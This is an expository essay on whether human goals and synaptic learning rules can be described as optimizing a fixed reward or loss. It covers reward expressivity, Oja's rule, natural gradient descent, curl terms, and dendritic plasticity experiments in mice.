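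The variety of human goals doesn't refute a fixed objective, because people's abilities and opportunities vary too. When a fire alarm goes off, people in different rooms run to different doors, although they all want to get out quickly. Burrows may have had a fixed desire for admiration and an unusual talent for cleaning windows. Someone with the same desire and a good voice might have become a singer.

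It would be more telling if people kept pursuing a goal after it had stopped serving the signals that supposedly led them to it, and there is some evidence that they do. Holton's participants stayed with a goal even when switching would have earned more points. Gershman also discusses a three-step decision experiment by Cushman and Morris (2015), in which people tended to take efficient routes to a goal that had brought them rewards in the past, even when this was not the best policy overall.

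Both results suggest that a goal, once adopted, can guide behaviour partly on its own, but they don't rule out a fixed objective at a higher level. People might reconsider their goals too rarely, or choose them using outdated information. In the second experiment, the goals had value because of earlier rewards, so ordinary reinforcement learning could explain how people selected them. Findings from a few minutes in a laboratory also may not apply to years of practice with a squeegee.

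### When a person's rewards seem to change

A more serious challenge comes from experiences that change what a person finds rewarding. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that becoming a parent can be one of them. Before having a child, a woman can't fully know what it will be like, and afterwards she may care about different things. She might value quiet evenings with friends above almost everything before the child is born, and later be glad to give them up. It isn't clear which preferences she should use to decide whether to have a child.

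Gershman contrasts this with an animal choosing where to forage. Reinforcement learning has a standard method for such choices, in which an agent first selects a large action, like going to a particular group of trees, and then the smaller actions that carry it out. The reward function stays the same whichever trees it selects. He argues that having a baby is different because it radically changes what is rewarding.

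In the salt experiment, the rats' desires also changed radically, from disgust to eager pursuit, but a fixed rule could explain the change because their bodies had changed. A fixed rule may also explain the change in new parents, since parenthood affects hormones and sleep and brings daily contact with a baby. Perhaps people inherit rewards for looking after a baby that have little effect until they have one. A defender of the fixed objective can then say that a new parent has the same reward function as before, but that her body and surroundings now give it inputs it had never received.

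The comparison has limits. Researchers could trigger the rats' appetite with an injection and predict what the rats would want. Nobody can do this for most of what parents come to care about, such as a child's first school play. Inherited signals might explain why a parent is attached to her child, and learning might explain why the attachment extends to the play, but this sketch of an explanation has not yet been tested.

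Paul's problem would remain even if there were a fixed objective. The woman deciding whether to have a child can't consult a reward function hidden in her brainstem. She can use only what she knows and cares about now, plus what other parents tell her.

### Preferences that don't fit a simple reward

The forager with a risk budget was one example of a goal that a simple reward doesn't fit. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, David Abel and colleagues (2021) proved that for some tasks, no reward function works if rewards can depend only on the present situation and action. They also provided efficient methods for finding a suitable reward function or showing that none exists.

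Here is a simple case. A walker passes two trees, and her goal is to pass both on the same side. Left and left is fine, and so is right and right, but she doesn't want to mix them. Let f be the reward at the first tree and g the reward at the second, each depending only on the side she takes there. The totals are:

- left, left: f(L) + g(L)
- right, right: f(R) + g(R)
- left, right: f(L) + g(R)
- right, left: f(R) + g(L)

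The scores of the two matching walks add up to f(L) + f(R) + g(L) + g(R), and so do the scores of the two mixed walks. Therefore, no choice of f and g can make both matching walks score higher than both mixed ones.

The problem disappears if the walker's situation includes a memory of the first tree. We can then give her a reward of 1 at the second tree if the sides match and 0 otherwise. Many ordinary goals need this sort of memory. Masters's record counts different pubs, so the reward for entering one depends on whether he has been there before. If we describe his situation by listing which of the 46,495 pubs he has visited, there are 2^46,495 possible lists. A reward function over all these situations exists in principle and is easy to state in words, but nobody could learn a separate value for each one.

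The walker violates one of Bowling's conditions for the reward hypothesis. Under this condition, adding the same first step to two possible futures may scale the difference in their values by a set factor, but it must not reverse their order. For the walker, left is the better choice at the second tree after going left first, but the worse choice after going right first.

Memory doesn't help in the case of the forager, who preferred a coin toss to either of its outcomes, because the average reward of a toss can't be higher than the reward of its better outcome. We could add a reward for tossing the coin, but that would reward the toss itself, when the forager only wanted its effect on the risk.

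People could still have a fixed objective despite these results. A person could have a fixed preference for matching sides, or for staying within a risk budget, that no simple reward function expresses. The results show that "fixed objective" and "fixed reward" are different claims, and that whether a reward function can express an objective depends heavily on what counts as part of the situation.

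### Rewriting a changing goal as a fixed objective

Adding memory to the situation made it possible to express the walker's goal. The same technique can redescribe almost any agent that changes its goals as one whose goals stay fixed. Gershman accepts that any two-level agent of the kind his own theory describes has an equivalent single-level description.

Imagine an agent whose goal is sometimes to be at the piano and sometimes to be at the chessboard. Described in the usual way, its reward function changes whenever its goal does. But we can treat the current goal as part of the agent's situation, alongside its location. Then there are four situations:

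| Location | Current goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Piano | Piano | 1 |
| Piano | Chess | 0 |
| Chessboard | Piano | 0 |
| Chessboard | Chess | 1 |

This table never changes. Choosing a new goal is now an action that moves the agent from one row to another. To describe how the agent chooses its goals, we use the score it gives them as the reward. For Gershman's agent this score is the prediction error, which depends on the agent's value estimates, so we also have to include those estimates in its situation.

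A person can also change the way she chooses goals. She might choose by what impresses her friends at 18 and by what interests her at 40. But we can include her current way of choosing in the situation as well, and write down a fixed objective above it. If she changes how she picks her way of choosing, we can do the same again. The regress argument for a fixed objective is that whenever a critic finds something that changes, a defender can move it into the situation.

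The argument works even for an agent that uses no score. If we count everything that affects its next choice as part of the situation, we can give a perfect score to whatever it does, as with the bottle cap.

So if we can include anything we like in the situation, a fixed objective trivially exists, and neither Burrows's record nor a parent's change of heart could count against it. For the same reason, the argument is no evidence for Byrnes's inherited signals or for homeostatic reward. A formal description can contain a fixed objective that was not inherited and that no part of the brain calculates. Learning rules raise a similar question about whether an observer can always describe them as reducing some loss.

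The rewriting doesn't determine how the agent actually works. Suppose there are 1,000 possible situations and the agent could adopt any of them as its goal. A one-level agent has to deal with a million combinations of situation and goal. An agent that first settles on a goal and then pursues it only has to plan across 1,000 situations at a time. Gershman gives this as a reason for keeping the two levels apart. He also notes a drawback, that the agent may persist with a bad goal. People often do persist too long, which is some evidence that they work in a similar way. A one-level description can match this behaviour by adding a penalty for switching goals, but it gives us no reason to expect that penalty in advance.

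It also leaves open whether anyone can predict which goals a person will adopt. A useful theory of inherited objectives would have to list the signals first and then predict what happens when circumstances change. If Burrows wanted admiration, he should lose interest in a record that nobody will hear about. If he kept practising alone in an empty building, a defender of the theory could say that he also inherited a desire for mastery. That might be true, but the defender would then need a new prediction, such as that Burrows will stop once he can no longer get faster.

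## Can every learning rule be described as reducing a loss?

An engineer training a neural network writes down the loss first and derives the learning rule from it. Neuroscientists have to work backwards, measuring some of the changes in a brain's synapses and then asking whether those changes reduce a loss. For goals, an observer can always write down a fixed objective by including enough in the description of the situation. This is less useful for learning rules because, once we decide which parameters count, some rules provably reduce no fixed loss.

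Published answers disagree, largely over what counts as gradient descent. *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Ott, 2019) states that any learning rule can be described as the optimization of a cost function. *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) proves something close to this for rules that improve performance. But *Curl Descent* (Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic, 2025) describes rules that can improve performance without being gradient descent on any objective. A few examples with two parameters can show what disagreement remains once the definition is settled.

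### Improvement and the gradient

Blake Richards and Konrad Kording (2023), in *The study of plasticity has always been about gradients*, argue that changes in synapses can improve performance only if they correlate with a gradient. For small changes, this follows from what a gradient is. Suppose a loss depends on the strengths of two synapses, and its gradient at their present strengths is (−3, 1). Strengthening the first synapse then lowers the loss, and strengthening the second raises it, a third as fast. If the strengths change by small amounts a and b, the loss changes by about

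−3a + b

Steepest descent follows the negative gradient, (3, −1). If both synapses instead get stronger by 0.1, the loss changes by −0.3 + 0.1 = −0.2, so performance improves even though the second synapse changed in the wrong direction.

To compare this update with steepest descent, we can multiply the two component by component and add the results: 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.2. This sum, called the dot product, equals the amount by which the loss falls. It is positive whenever the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. Richards and Kording's correlation therefore requires only that the update point into the downhill half of all possible directions, and many rules that look nothing like gradient descent can meet that requirement.

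Even this requirement doesn't always apply to large changes. A large change to the synapses might start uphill on the loss but cross a ridge into a deeper valley, which improves performance. This can't happen if the loss is shaped like a single bowl, but the losses of neural networks are rarely that simple.

### A learning rule with no loss in it

Many theories of learning in the brain begin with a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. If x is the activity of the sending neuron and y that of the receiving one, the synapse changes in proportion to xy. The formula contains no target and no error. It also lets synapses grow without limit, because stronger synapses make the receiving neuron more active, which strengthens them again. In 1982 the Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja solved this problem with a second term that weakens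 synapses when the output is strong:

change in w = y(x − yw)

Consider a neuron with two inputs that fluctuate independently around zero, with variances of 3 and 1. Its output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which has a variance of V = 3w₁² + w₂². Averaged over many inputs, Oja's rule becomes

- change in w₁ = 3w₁ − Vw₁
- change in w₂ = w₂ − Vw₂

If the weights start at (0.6, 0.8), V is 1.72 and the update is proportional to (0.77, −0.58). The first weight grows and the second shrinks until they reach (1, 0), where V is 3. The neuron then passes on only the input that varies most, which gives its output the highest variance possible for weights whose squares add up to 1.

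So this rule does have an objective, which is the variance of the output relative to the size of the weights, V/(w₁² + w₂²). Small steps of the averaged rule never lower it. But the synapses don't calculate this ratio, just as a device that moves a weight a tenth of the way towards 2 doesn't calculate a squared error. Ott calls this indirect optimization, in contrast to deep learning, where the designer specifies a loss and a computer works out its gradient. He also gives the example of a Hebbian rule that depends on the exact timing of spikes, which some researchers interpret as approximate gradient descent.

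### A test for an ordinary gradient

We can check whether an update follows the ordinary gradient of some loss without guessing the loss. Suppose there are two parameters, x and y, and the update is the negative gradient of a loss L. The update to x is then −∂L/∂x, and the update to y is −∂L/∂y. Differentiating the first with respect to y gives the same result as differentiating the second with respect to x, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function. A small change in y must therefore affect the update to x exactly as much as the same change in x affects the update to y.

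With more parameters, this must hold for every pair, which means the matrix of partial derivatives of the update must be symmetric. If the parameter space has no holes, symmetry everywhere also guarantees that a suitable loss exists.

Oja's rule fails this test. In the example above, the update to w₁ changes with w₂ at a rate of −2w₁w₂, while the update to w₂ changes with w₁ at a rate of −6w₁w₂. At (0.6, 0.8) these rates are −0.96 and −2.88. No function of the two weights therefore has Oja's rule as its ordinary gradient, yet the rule steadily improves an objective. So a rule can fail the test and still reduce a loss.

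An even simpler rule makes it easier to see how this is possible. Let the update at the point (x, y) be

(−x − y, x − y)

A nudge to y affects the first component at a rate of −1, and a nudge to x affects the second at a rate of +1, so the rule fails the test. Now take the loss ½(x² + y²), whose gradient is (x, y). The rate at which the loss changes is

x(−x − y) + y(x − y) = −x² − y²

This is negative everywhere except at the origin, where the loss is already zero, so the rule always reduces the loss. But it spirals in towards the origin, whereas gradient descent would go there in a straight line.

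### Changing the ruler

The spiral becomes steepest descent if we measure distance differently. "Steepest" means the biggest drop in the loss for a step of a given length, so it depends on how we measure length. At the point (1, 0), the update is (−1, 1) and the negative gradient is (−1, 0). Ordinarily a step (a, b) has a squared length of a² + b². Suppose we use this formula instead:

squared length = 2a² + 2ab + b²

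The straight step (−1, 0) now has a squared length of 2, and the diagonal step (−1, 1) has a squared length of 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. For small steps in these two directions, the same decrease in a reduces the loss by the same amount, because the loss has zero slope along the second coordinate at this point. The diagonal step covers a shorter distance for that reduction, and no other direction reduces the loss more per unit of distance.

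A formula like this is called a metric. We can write it as a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The matrix is symmetric, and it is also positive definite, which means that it gives every step other than (0, 0) a positive length. Multiplying it by the update gives

(2 × (−1) + 1 × 1, 1 × (−1) + 1 × 1) = (−1, 0)

which is the negative gradient. Natural gradient descent is steepest descent under a chosen metric M, so its update u satisfies

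M × u = negative gradient

Some researchers reserve the name for one metric from statistics, but Shoji and colleagues allow any symmetric positive definite matrix, which may change from point to point.

In the spiral, the matrix has to change as the parameters circle the origin. At (0, 1), the update is (−1, −1) and the negative gradient is (0, −1). The matrix above would turn this update into (−3, −2) instead of (0, −1). A matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) does give the negative gradient there.

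### Why a suitable metric always exists

Shoji and colleagues showed that finding such a metric takes no luck. Let d be the negative gradient and u the update, and suppose the loss is falling, so that their dot product is positive. For two parameters, choose any nonzero vector v at right angles to u. Then the metric

M = ddᵀ/(d · u) + vvᵀ

turns u into d. Here ddᵀ is the table of all products of one component of d with another. The first part of M turns u into d, and the second part adds nothing, because v is at right angles to u. With more parameters, the second part uses more vectors, enough to span all the directions at right angles to u.

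In the spiral at (1, 0), d · u is 1 and we can take v = (1, 1). The first part has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), the second has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and their sum is the metric we used. Doubling v gives another valid metric, with rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). There are infinitely many valid metrics, and Shoji and colleagues proved that this formula produces all of them.

Mathematicians already knew a version of the result for parameters that change continuously. Shoji and colleagues extended it to learning in separate steps, provided the steps are small enough, and to rules with a random element, where the average update takes this form. The result can fail for large steps, for the same reason that the correlation with the gradient can. With a single weight, for example, a metric is just a positive number, so it can change the length of a downhill step but can't reverse its direction to cross a ridge.

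The theorem also allows the loss to rise at times, as long as it is always lower than it was some fixed period earlier. Suppose a learner's loss goes 10, 8, 9, 7, 8, 6. It rises on every second step, but it is always lower than it was two steps earlier. If we average each pair of neighbouring values, we get 9, 8.5, 8, 7.5 and 7, which falls every time. The theorem applies to this average, so the rule follows the average's gradient. But the average includes the learner's next loss, so it depends on the learning rule as well as on the task.

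Shoji and colleagues also extend the theorem to losses that change over time, by treating time as an extra parameter that increases at a constant rate. This is reasonable when the task itself changes, but without some restriction it makes the theorem trivial. The "loss" −t, where t is the time on a clock, falls whatever the learner does. Any rule would then count as natural gradient descent, and so would an object that doesn't learn. The theorem is informative only if we hold the loss fixed or have independent reasons for the way it changes.

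A valid metric may also fail to exist at the minimum. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a parameter that follows the rule "change x by −x" and a loss of x⁴. The loss always falls until x reaches zero. For this rule to be steepest descent, the metric has to be 4x², which is zero at x = 0 and therefore isn't valid there. If we exclude that point, the metric is valid everywhere else. The spiral has a similar problem with the loss ½(x² + y²). The matrix it needs near the origin depends on the direction of approach, so no single matrix works at the origin.

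### A rule that brains might find easier

Shoji and colleagues also tried their construction on a rule more relevant to the brain. Deep networks usually learn by backpropagation, which calculates the gradient by sending errors backwards through the network and multiplying them by the same weights the network applied to the forward signals. This is hard to imagine in a brain, because a synapse carries signals in one direction, so a separate return connection would have to match its strength.

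Feedback alignment avoids the problem by sending the errors back through fixed random weights. The resulting updates aren't the gradient of the loss, and Ninou and colleagues note that they will rarely be the gradient of any other function either. Networks still learn this way, partly because their forward weights come to line up with the random ones.

Shoji and colleagues trained a small linear network with feedback alignment to recognize handwritten digits. The loss went up on some steps, but the average loss fell, and they calculated a metric relating the network's updates to those of backpropagation. This result illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, since the proof guarantees a metric whenever the loss falls and the steps are small enough. The theorem doesn't explain why feedback alignment works, because we have to know that a rule reduces a loss before we can apply the theorem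 to it.

### Going round in circles

Some learning rules are not covered by any version of the theorem with a fixed loss. For example, the update (−y, x) moves a point (x, y) in a circle around the origin, so a learner that starts at (1, 0) eventually returns there. If a fixed loss fell all the way round, it would be lower at the end of the lap than at the start. This is impossible because the start and end are the same point, where a fixed loss has only one value.

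This argument applies to every possible loss. It also applies to the averaged version of the theorem, because a learner that keeps returning to the same point can't keep lowering its average loss. Ott's claim that we can describe any learning rule as optimizing a cost is therefore too strong, at least if he means one fixed function of the parameters.

The spiral is the sum of a straight path to the origin and this rotation:

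(−x − y, x − y) = (−x, −y) + (−y, x)

The first part is an ordinary gradient. The second is a curl term, which circulates in parameter space and isn't the gradient of any function. A rule with a curl term can still reduce a loss, as the spiral does, as long as the gradient part keeps it moving downhill.

The theorem still applies when the gradient part is very weak. If we shrink that part to a hundredth of its size, the update becomes (−0.01x − y, x − 0.01y). The learner now circles the origin many times, and its loss falls by about 12% on each lap. This is still natural gradient descent, although someone who saw only one lap would probably call it rotation.

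The cost of this description is a badly distorted ruler. Mathematicians measure the distortion by the metric's condition number, which compares the squared lengths it gives to ordinary unit steps in the longest and shortest directions. An undistorted metric has a condition number of 1. Shoji and colleagues derived the smallest condition number that any valid metric can have, which depends only on the angle between the update and steepest descent:

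| Angle | Smallest condition number |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 45° | 5.8 |
| 80° | 131 |
| 89° | about 13,000 |

The original spiral has an angle of 45 degrees everywhere. The weak version has an angle of about 89.4 degrees and a condition number of roughly 40,000. At 90 degrees, no metric works. These numbers are more useful than the label "natural gradient descent" because they measure how far a rule departs from the gradient of a particular loss.

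### Synapses that learn the wrong way

Ninou and colleagues argue that curl terms arise easily in networks with some basic features of the brain. Two such features are the mix of learning rules and the mix of neuron types. Some synapses follow Hebbian rules and others follow anti-Hebbian rules, which weaken a synapse when the neurons on both sides are active together. Some neurons excite their targets and others inhibit them. In one of the paper's models, all the synapses follow the same Hebbian rule with some decay, but the mix of excitatory and inhibitory neurons still produces curl terms unless the inhibitory neurons receive no input from outside the network.

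Synapses that change in opposite ways don't always produce curl terms. Ninou and colleagues discuss a network designed so that its Hebbian and anti-Hebbian synapses jointly reduce a single loss. A reward-based rule can also reverse a synapse's change when an outcome is bad, which is what reducing a loss would require. So finding such synapses is not enough to rule out gradient descent.

To study the effect of curl terms, Ninou and colleagues took ordinary gradient descent and reversed the sign of the update for some synapses. The smallest model has two weights. The learner multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the right answer is to multiply the input by s, which we can take to be positive. If the input has a variance of 1, the loss is

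L = ½(s − w₁w₂)²

Call the shortfall e = s − w₁w₂. The updates are then:

| | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | w₂e | w₁e |
| Second weight reversed | w₂e | −w₁e |

Every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = s solves the task under both rules, because e is then zero and nothing changes. But the reversed rule can't always reach a solution. Consider how w₁² + w₂² changes over time when the steps are tiny:

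2w₁(w₂e) + 2w₂(−w₁e) = 0

The two terms cancel, so w₁² + w₂² keeps its starting value and the weights can only move around a circle. The product w₁w₂ is at most half of w₁² + w₂², a maximum it reaches when the weights are equal. A learner that starts with w₁² + w₂² below 2s can therefore never reach w₁w₂ = s. The equations in the preprint of *Curl Descent* imply this threshold of 2s, although the preprint gives it as s.

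Suppose s is 1. A learner that starts at (0.5, 0.5) has w₁² + w₂² = 0.5, which is below 2, so it circles forever. It starts where the loss on its circle is lowest, at about 0.28, and the loss rises to 0.78 a quarter of the way round, at (0.5, −0.5), before falling again. Gradient descent from the same point would move both weights up to 1 and solve the task.

A learner that starts at (0, 2) has w₁² + w₂² = 4. It moves a short way round its circle to about (0.52, 1.93), where the product is 1, and stops. This solution is stable, meaning that the weights stay close to it after a small disturbance. In general, the solutions where w₂ is larger than w₁ in size remain stable under the reversed rule, but the other half, where w₂ is smaller, become unstable.

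One advantage of the reversed rule is that it can avoid getting stuck at the origin, where both weights are zero and neither can change, although the loss is still ½. Gradient descent starting at (1.5, −1.5) moves straight towards the origin and stays there unless some random disturbance moves it away. Starting from the same point, which lies on the circle w₁² + w₂² = 4.5, the reversed rule goes around the origin and settles at about (−0.48, −2.07), which solves the task.

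### Does the theorem cover these rules?

Ninou and colleagues reply to Shoji and colleagues that the theorem requires a loss that falls over time, and that their two-weight learner violates this requirement when it circles. The objection is correct but applies only to some starting points. Changing the first weight lowers the loss at a rate of w₂²e², while changing the second raises it at a rate of w₁²e², so the loss falls whenever |w₂| > |w₁| and the task isn't solved yet. Starting from (0, 2), the learner meets both conditions until it reaches its solution, so the theorem supplies a metric for every point on the path before the solution.

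They also object that reversing a sign multiplies the gradient by a matrix that isn't positive definite, so it doesn't correspond to a metric. That matrix doesn't define a metric, but a different matrix may produce the same update. At (1, 2), for example, steepest descent is (−2, −1) and the reversed rule gives (−2, 1). The angle between them is about 53 degrees, which is less than 90, so the formula yields a valid metric even though one weight changes in the wrong direction.

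The same learning rule can therefore count as natural gradient descent from one starting point and not from another. The papers don't contradict each other, because the theorem is about rules that reduce a loss and Ninou and colleagues study some cases where the rule doesn't. In their larger networks, they saw no failures to reduce the loss when only a minority of the output synapses had reversed rules, but they can't rule out failures from unusual starting points.

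A learner that circles may still have objectives, but several instead of one. In the two-weight model, the first weight changes to reduce L and the second to reduce −L, so their objectives conflict. The pure rotation (−y, x) also fits this description, because x changes in the direction that lowers the product xy and y changes in the direction that raises it. Marblestone and colleagues proposed that the brain has many cost functions. If some of them conflict, the brain's learning as a whole might reduce none of them, which would be hard to detect by searching for one loss that covers every synapse.

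### How much reversal a network can stand

Reversing one of only two weights reverses half of the learner, but larger networks allow smaller disturbances. Ninou and colleagues analysed networks with M inputs, N hidden neurons and one output. A second network of the same shape, called the teacher, provided the right answers. They calculated whether the weights would stay near a correct solution after a tiny change, assuming very large linear networks with random weights.

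Whether the solutions stay stable depends on which synapses have reversed learning rules and on the compression ratio M/N, the number of inputs divided by the number of hidden neurons. If the reversed rules are at synapses from the inputs to the hidden neurons, the solutions become unstable once the ratio exceeds about 0.3. A network with 100 inputs would need more than roughly 330 hidden neurons to stay stable. This limit changes only slightly with the share of inputs whose synapses have reversed rules. The share matters much more in the readout layer, the synapses from the hidden neurons to the output, where the solutions become unstable if more than half of the synapses have reversed rules.

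Networks with many hidden neurons tolerate reversed synapses better, perhaps because each input affects the output by many routes. Correct changes along most routes can then outweigh wrong changes along the rest.

In simulations of 220-neuron networks beyond these limits, the weights wandered chaotically and the networks failed to learn when the reversed synapses were between the inputs and the hidden neurons, but the networks often did well when those synapses were in the readout layer. In one test, the researchers started a network at an unstable solution with a disturbance of only 10⁻¹⁵. The error rose sharply, then fell as the weights settled at a different, stable solution. A network can therefore learn the task even if some solutions are unstable.

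The most surprising result came from networks with 100 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and a curved response function. Reversing the rule for one of their 1,010 weights, a readout weight, made them learn faster than they did with gradient descent. The advantage was statistically reliable with 500 or more training examples and held over a wide range of starting weights. It shrank as the researchers reversed the rule for more readout weights, but it persisted with up to half of them reversed. When the teacher's task became complex enough, both methods did badly and the advantage disappeared.

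This weight is only one of 1,010, but it is also one of the ten that lead to the output, so it affects everything the network produces. Ninou and colleagues think that it helps by temporarily increasing the loss, which lets the network leave regions where the gradient is nearly zero. The two-weight learner swings past the origin in a similar way, but they haven't fully explained what happens in the larger networks.

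These were small networks learning from artificial data, and the comparison was with plain gradient descent. The researchers say that further tests are needed on realistic tasks. According to the textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, nearly all of the best current models still use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a sample of the data at each step. The results show that a learner doesn't have to follow a gradient to learn well, but they give little reason to expect that reversing synapses would improve a large model.

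### What a free choice of metric leaves to predict

The theorem allows an observer to choose the metric after seeing the updates. Surace and colleagues had warned of the danger in this several years earlier. A loss is compatible with infinitely many paths until a metric is specified, which determines a single path.

They compare the problem to planning a route up a mountain. On an accurate map, a mountaineer can find the steepest route by always crossing the contour lines at right angles. If the map has been stretched at a slant, the same method gives a different route. For synapses, there is no obviously correct map. We could describe a synapse by its strength, the square root of its strength or the logarithm of its strength, and taking the ordinary gradient would give a different prediction in each case.

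One of their examples has a single parameter x, which starts at 2, and a loss of (x − 1)². By the time gradient descent on x has brought x down to 1.61, gradient descent on the square root of x, with the same learning rate, has brought x down to 1.07. With one parameter, the choice of which quantity to run gradient descent on changes only the speed, but with two or more it can also change the path the parameters take.

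This problem is worse when the parameters have different units. A synapse has some probability of releasing its chemical messenger, and when it does, it produces a response that we might measure in millivolts. To say which combined change in probability and response size is steepest, we need to know how many millivolts count as the same distance as a ten-percentage-point change in probability. In ordinary gradient descent, the choice of units determines this implicitly.

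A metric for n parameters consists of n(n + 1)/2 separate numbers at every point. That is 3 numbers for two parameters and 510,555 for a network with 1,010 weights. An observed update to that network provides only 1,010 numbers to constrain the metric, so unless something else restricts it, a researcher can nearly always find a metric that fits the update.

How much a theory predicts therefore depends on what it fixes in advance. For a learner at (1, 0), the possibilities are:

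| Fixed before the observation | Prediction for the next small update |
|---|---|
| Loss ½(x² + y²) and the ordinary metric | Straight towards the origin |
| Loss ½(x² + y²) only | Any direction that makes x smaller |
| Neither | Any direction at all |

In the last case, the theory still predicts that paths won't return to their starting point, but this prediction requires no knowledge of the loss, and a researcher would have to follow the parameters for a long time to test it.

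Surace and colleagues suggest several ways to fix the metric independently. One is to base it on energy. Raising a synapse's release probability from 0.9 to 1.0 might take more energy than raising it from 0.5 to 0.6, in which case the first change should count as a greater distance. Another is to treat neurons of the same type alike. A third is to count equal percentage changes as equal distances, as in Weber's law, the finding that the smallest difference people notice is proportional to the size of what they are comparing.

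The percentage rule and ordinary gradient descent make different predictions. Suppose two synapses have strengths of 1 and 10, and the loss falls equally fast as either one grows. Ordinary gradient descent would strengthen both by the same amount. If equal percentage changes count as equal distances, steepest descent would strengthen the second synapse by 100 times as much as the first. A researcher who had good reason to believe the assumed loss was correct could tell the two theories apart by measuring both changes.

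Another candidate is the Fisher information metric from statistics, which measures how much a change in parameters alters the probabilities they describe. It has special mathematical properties and has been useful in machine learning, but Surace and colleagues see no clear reason why natural selection would favour it.

Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, describe a rapid increase in theories that start from an objective and derive how synapses should change, with relatively limited experimental confirmation. Measurements of real synapses can test such a theory only if researchers commit to it, including its loss, before seeing the data. In the spiral, for instance, a researcher could use the updates near (1, 0) and (0, 1) to propose that the metric turns with the learner's position around the origin. She would then have to predict the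 updates near (−1, 0) without adjusting the metric again.

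## Do the changes measured in brains follow the gradient of a loss?

Even if a researcher commits to a loss and a way of measuring distance before seeing any data, her experiment won't test the theory if a rival learning rule predicts the same changes. Suppose a neuron has two synapses of strengths 0.8 and 0.6, each carrying an input of 1, so that its output is 1.4. If the output should have been 1 and the loss is half the squared error, gradient descent weakens both synapses. A Hebbian rule strengthens both, since the neuron and its two input neurons are all active. Measuring either synapse would therefore tell the two theories apart, but it wouldn't if the output should have been 2, because both rules would then strengthen both synapses.

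Bredenberg and Savin describe the theorist's job as stating an objective and then showing that the proposed changes in synapses improve it. Doing both doesn't prove that the brain has that objective. A setting of the synapses that minimizes one loss also minimizes infinitely many others, so one objective can be mistaken for another. For example, changes in synapses may keep a neuron's excitatory and inhibitory inputs in balance. Balance could be the objective or a side effect of learning to predict sensory input. To find out, someone would need to test a case where better prediction requires less balance.

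A convincing test therefore needs a loss named in advance, a predicted direction of change, and a rival rule that predicts a different direction. Studies often don't include a rival rule.

### Two learning rules in one neuron

The most direct approach is to watch individual synapses while an animal learns. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) did this with pyramidal neurons in the motor cortex of mice. These neurons receive signals on two sets of branches, the basal dendrites near the cell body and the apical dendrites that reach towards the surface of the brain. Apical synapses tended to strengthen if they were active together with their neighbours on the branch, and basal synapses if they were active when the neuron fired. When the researchers blocked the neurons' firing, basal synapses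 strengthened less, but apical synapses changed as before.

In PsyPost's *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways*, Wright describes this as a challenge to the usual assumption that a neuron has one uniform learning rule. It is less of a challenge to the idea of a single loss. Imagine a neuron that multiplies a basal signal, w₁x₁, by an apical signal, w₂x₂, and whose output falls short of its target by e. Gradient descent then makes these changes:

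- change in w₁ = e × x₁ × (apical signal)
- change in w₂ = e × x₂ × (basal signal)

An experimenter would find that strengthening depends on different things in the two places, although both changes reduce the same loss.

Neither of the rules in the mice involves an error, which is the main difficulty for explaining them with a loss. Oja's rule doesn't involve one either, but we can write down an objective and check that the rule improves it. We can't do that for these neurons until somebody proposes what the apical and basal changes jointly improve.

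Inferring a circuit's learning rules from what it can do is no easier. In *Memory by a thousand rules* (2025), Basile Confavreux and colleagues searched by computer for combinations of learning rules in simulated networks of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Each combination had four rules, one for each type of connection, such as excitatory to inhibitory. They found thousands of very different combinations that kept the networks' activity stable, and many of these networks could also form memories. So if we know only that a circuit stores memories, we know very little about its learning rules. A rule measured at one type of synapse may also be hard to interpret without knowing the other three.

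Some useful learning rules may have no natural objective. Bredenberg and Savin give the example of the Hopfield network, which uses a Hebbian rule to store patterns of activity. If the network starts near a stored pattern, its activity settles into that pattern, much as a person can recall a whole song from a few notes. The rule is useful because it lets the network recover stored patterns, not because each change in the synapses reduces some loss.

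### Signals tailored to single neurons

In a large network, an overall score doesn't show which neurons should change. Backpropagation deals with this by calculating a separate signal for each neuron, whereas dopamine reaches large groups of neurons at once. In MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals*, the neuroscientist Mark Harnett calls learning from this kind of broadcast inefficient, because all the neurons get the same signal.

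Tailored signals are hard to look for in a brain because nobody knows what a particular neuron contributes to, say, playing the piano. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by choosing what each neuron would contribute. They connected eight to ten neurons in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group, which we can call the plus neurons, turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other group, the minus neurons, turned it away. The mouse got a reward when the pattern reached the target. The researchers therefore knew the error at every moment and which way each neuron's activity should change to reduce it. Six mice learned the task.

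The researchers looked for teaching signals in the apical dendrites, which receive feedback from other parts of the brain. Activity in a dendrite mostly rises and falls with activity in the cell body, so for each neuron they fitted a line that predicted the size of an event in the dendrite from its size in the cell body. They then measured how much each event in the dendrite differed from the prediction. If the line predicts 8, the dendrite has amplified an event of size 10 by 2 and weakened an event of size 6 by 2.

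If every neuron received the same signal about success, the dendrites of both groups should amplify events while the error is falling. With tailored signals, only the plus neurons should do this, and the minus neurons should do the opposite. The minus neurons did the opposite, and the overall pattern appeared in all six mice. It also held among neurons whose cell bodies were equally active whether the error was falling or rising, so a difference in firing is unlikely to explain it.

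This experiment comes closer than most to a proper test because it has a defined error, a predicted direction for each group and a rival prediction. But the signals were faint. Before the outcome, a program using the dendritic signals could distinguish successful from unsuccessful trials with 57% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

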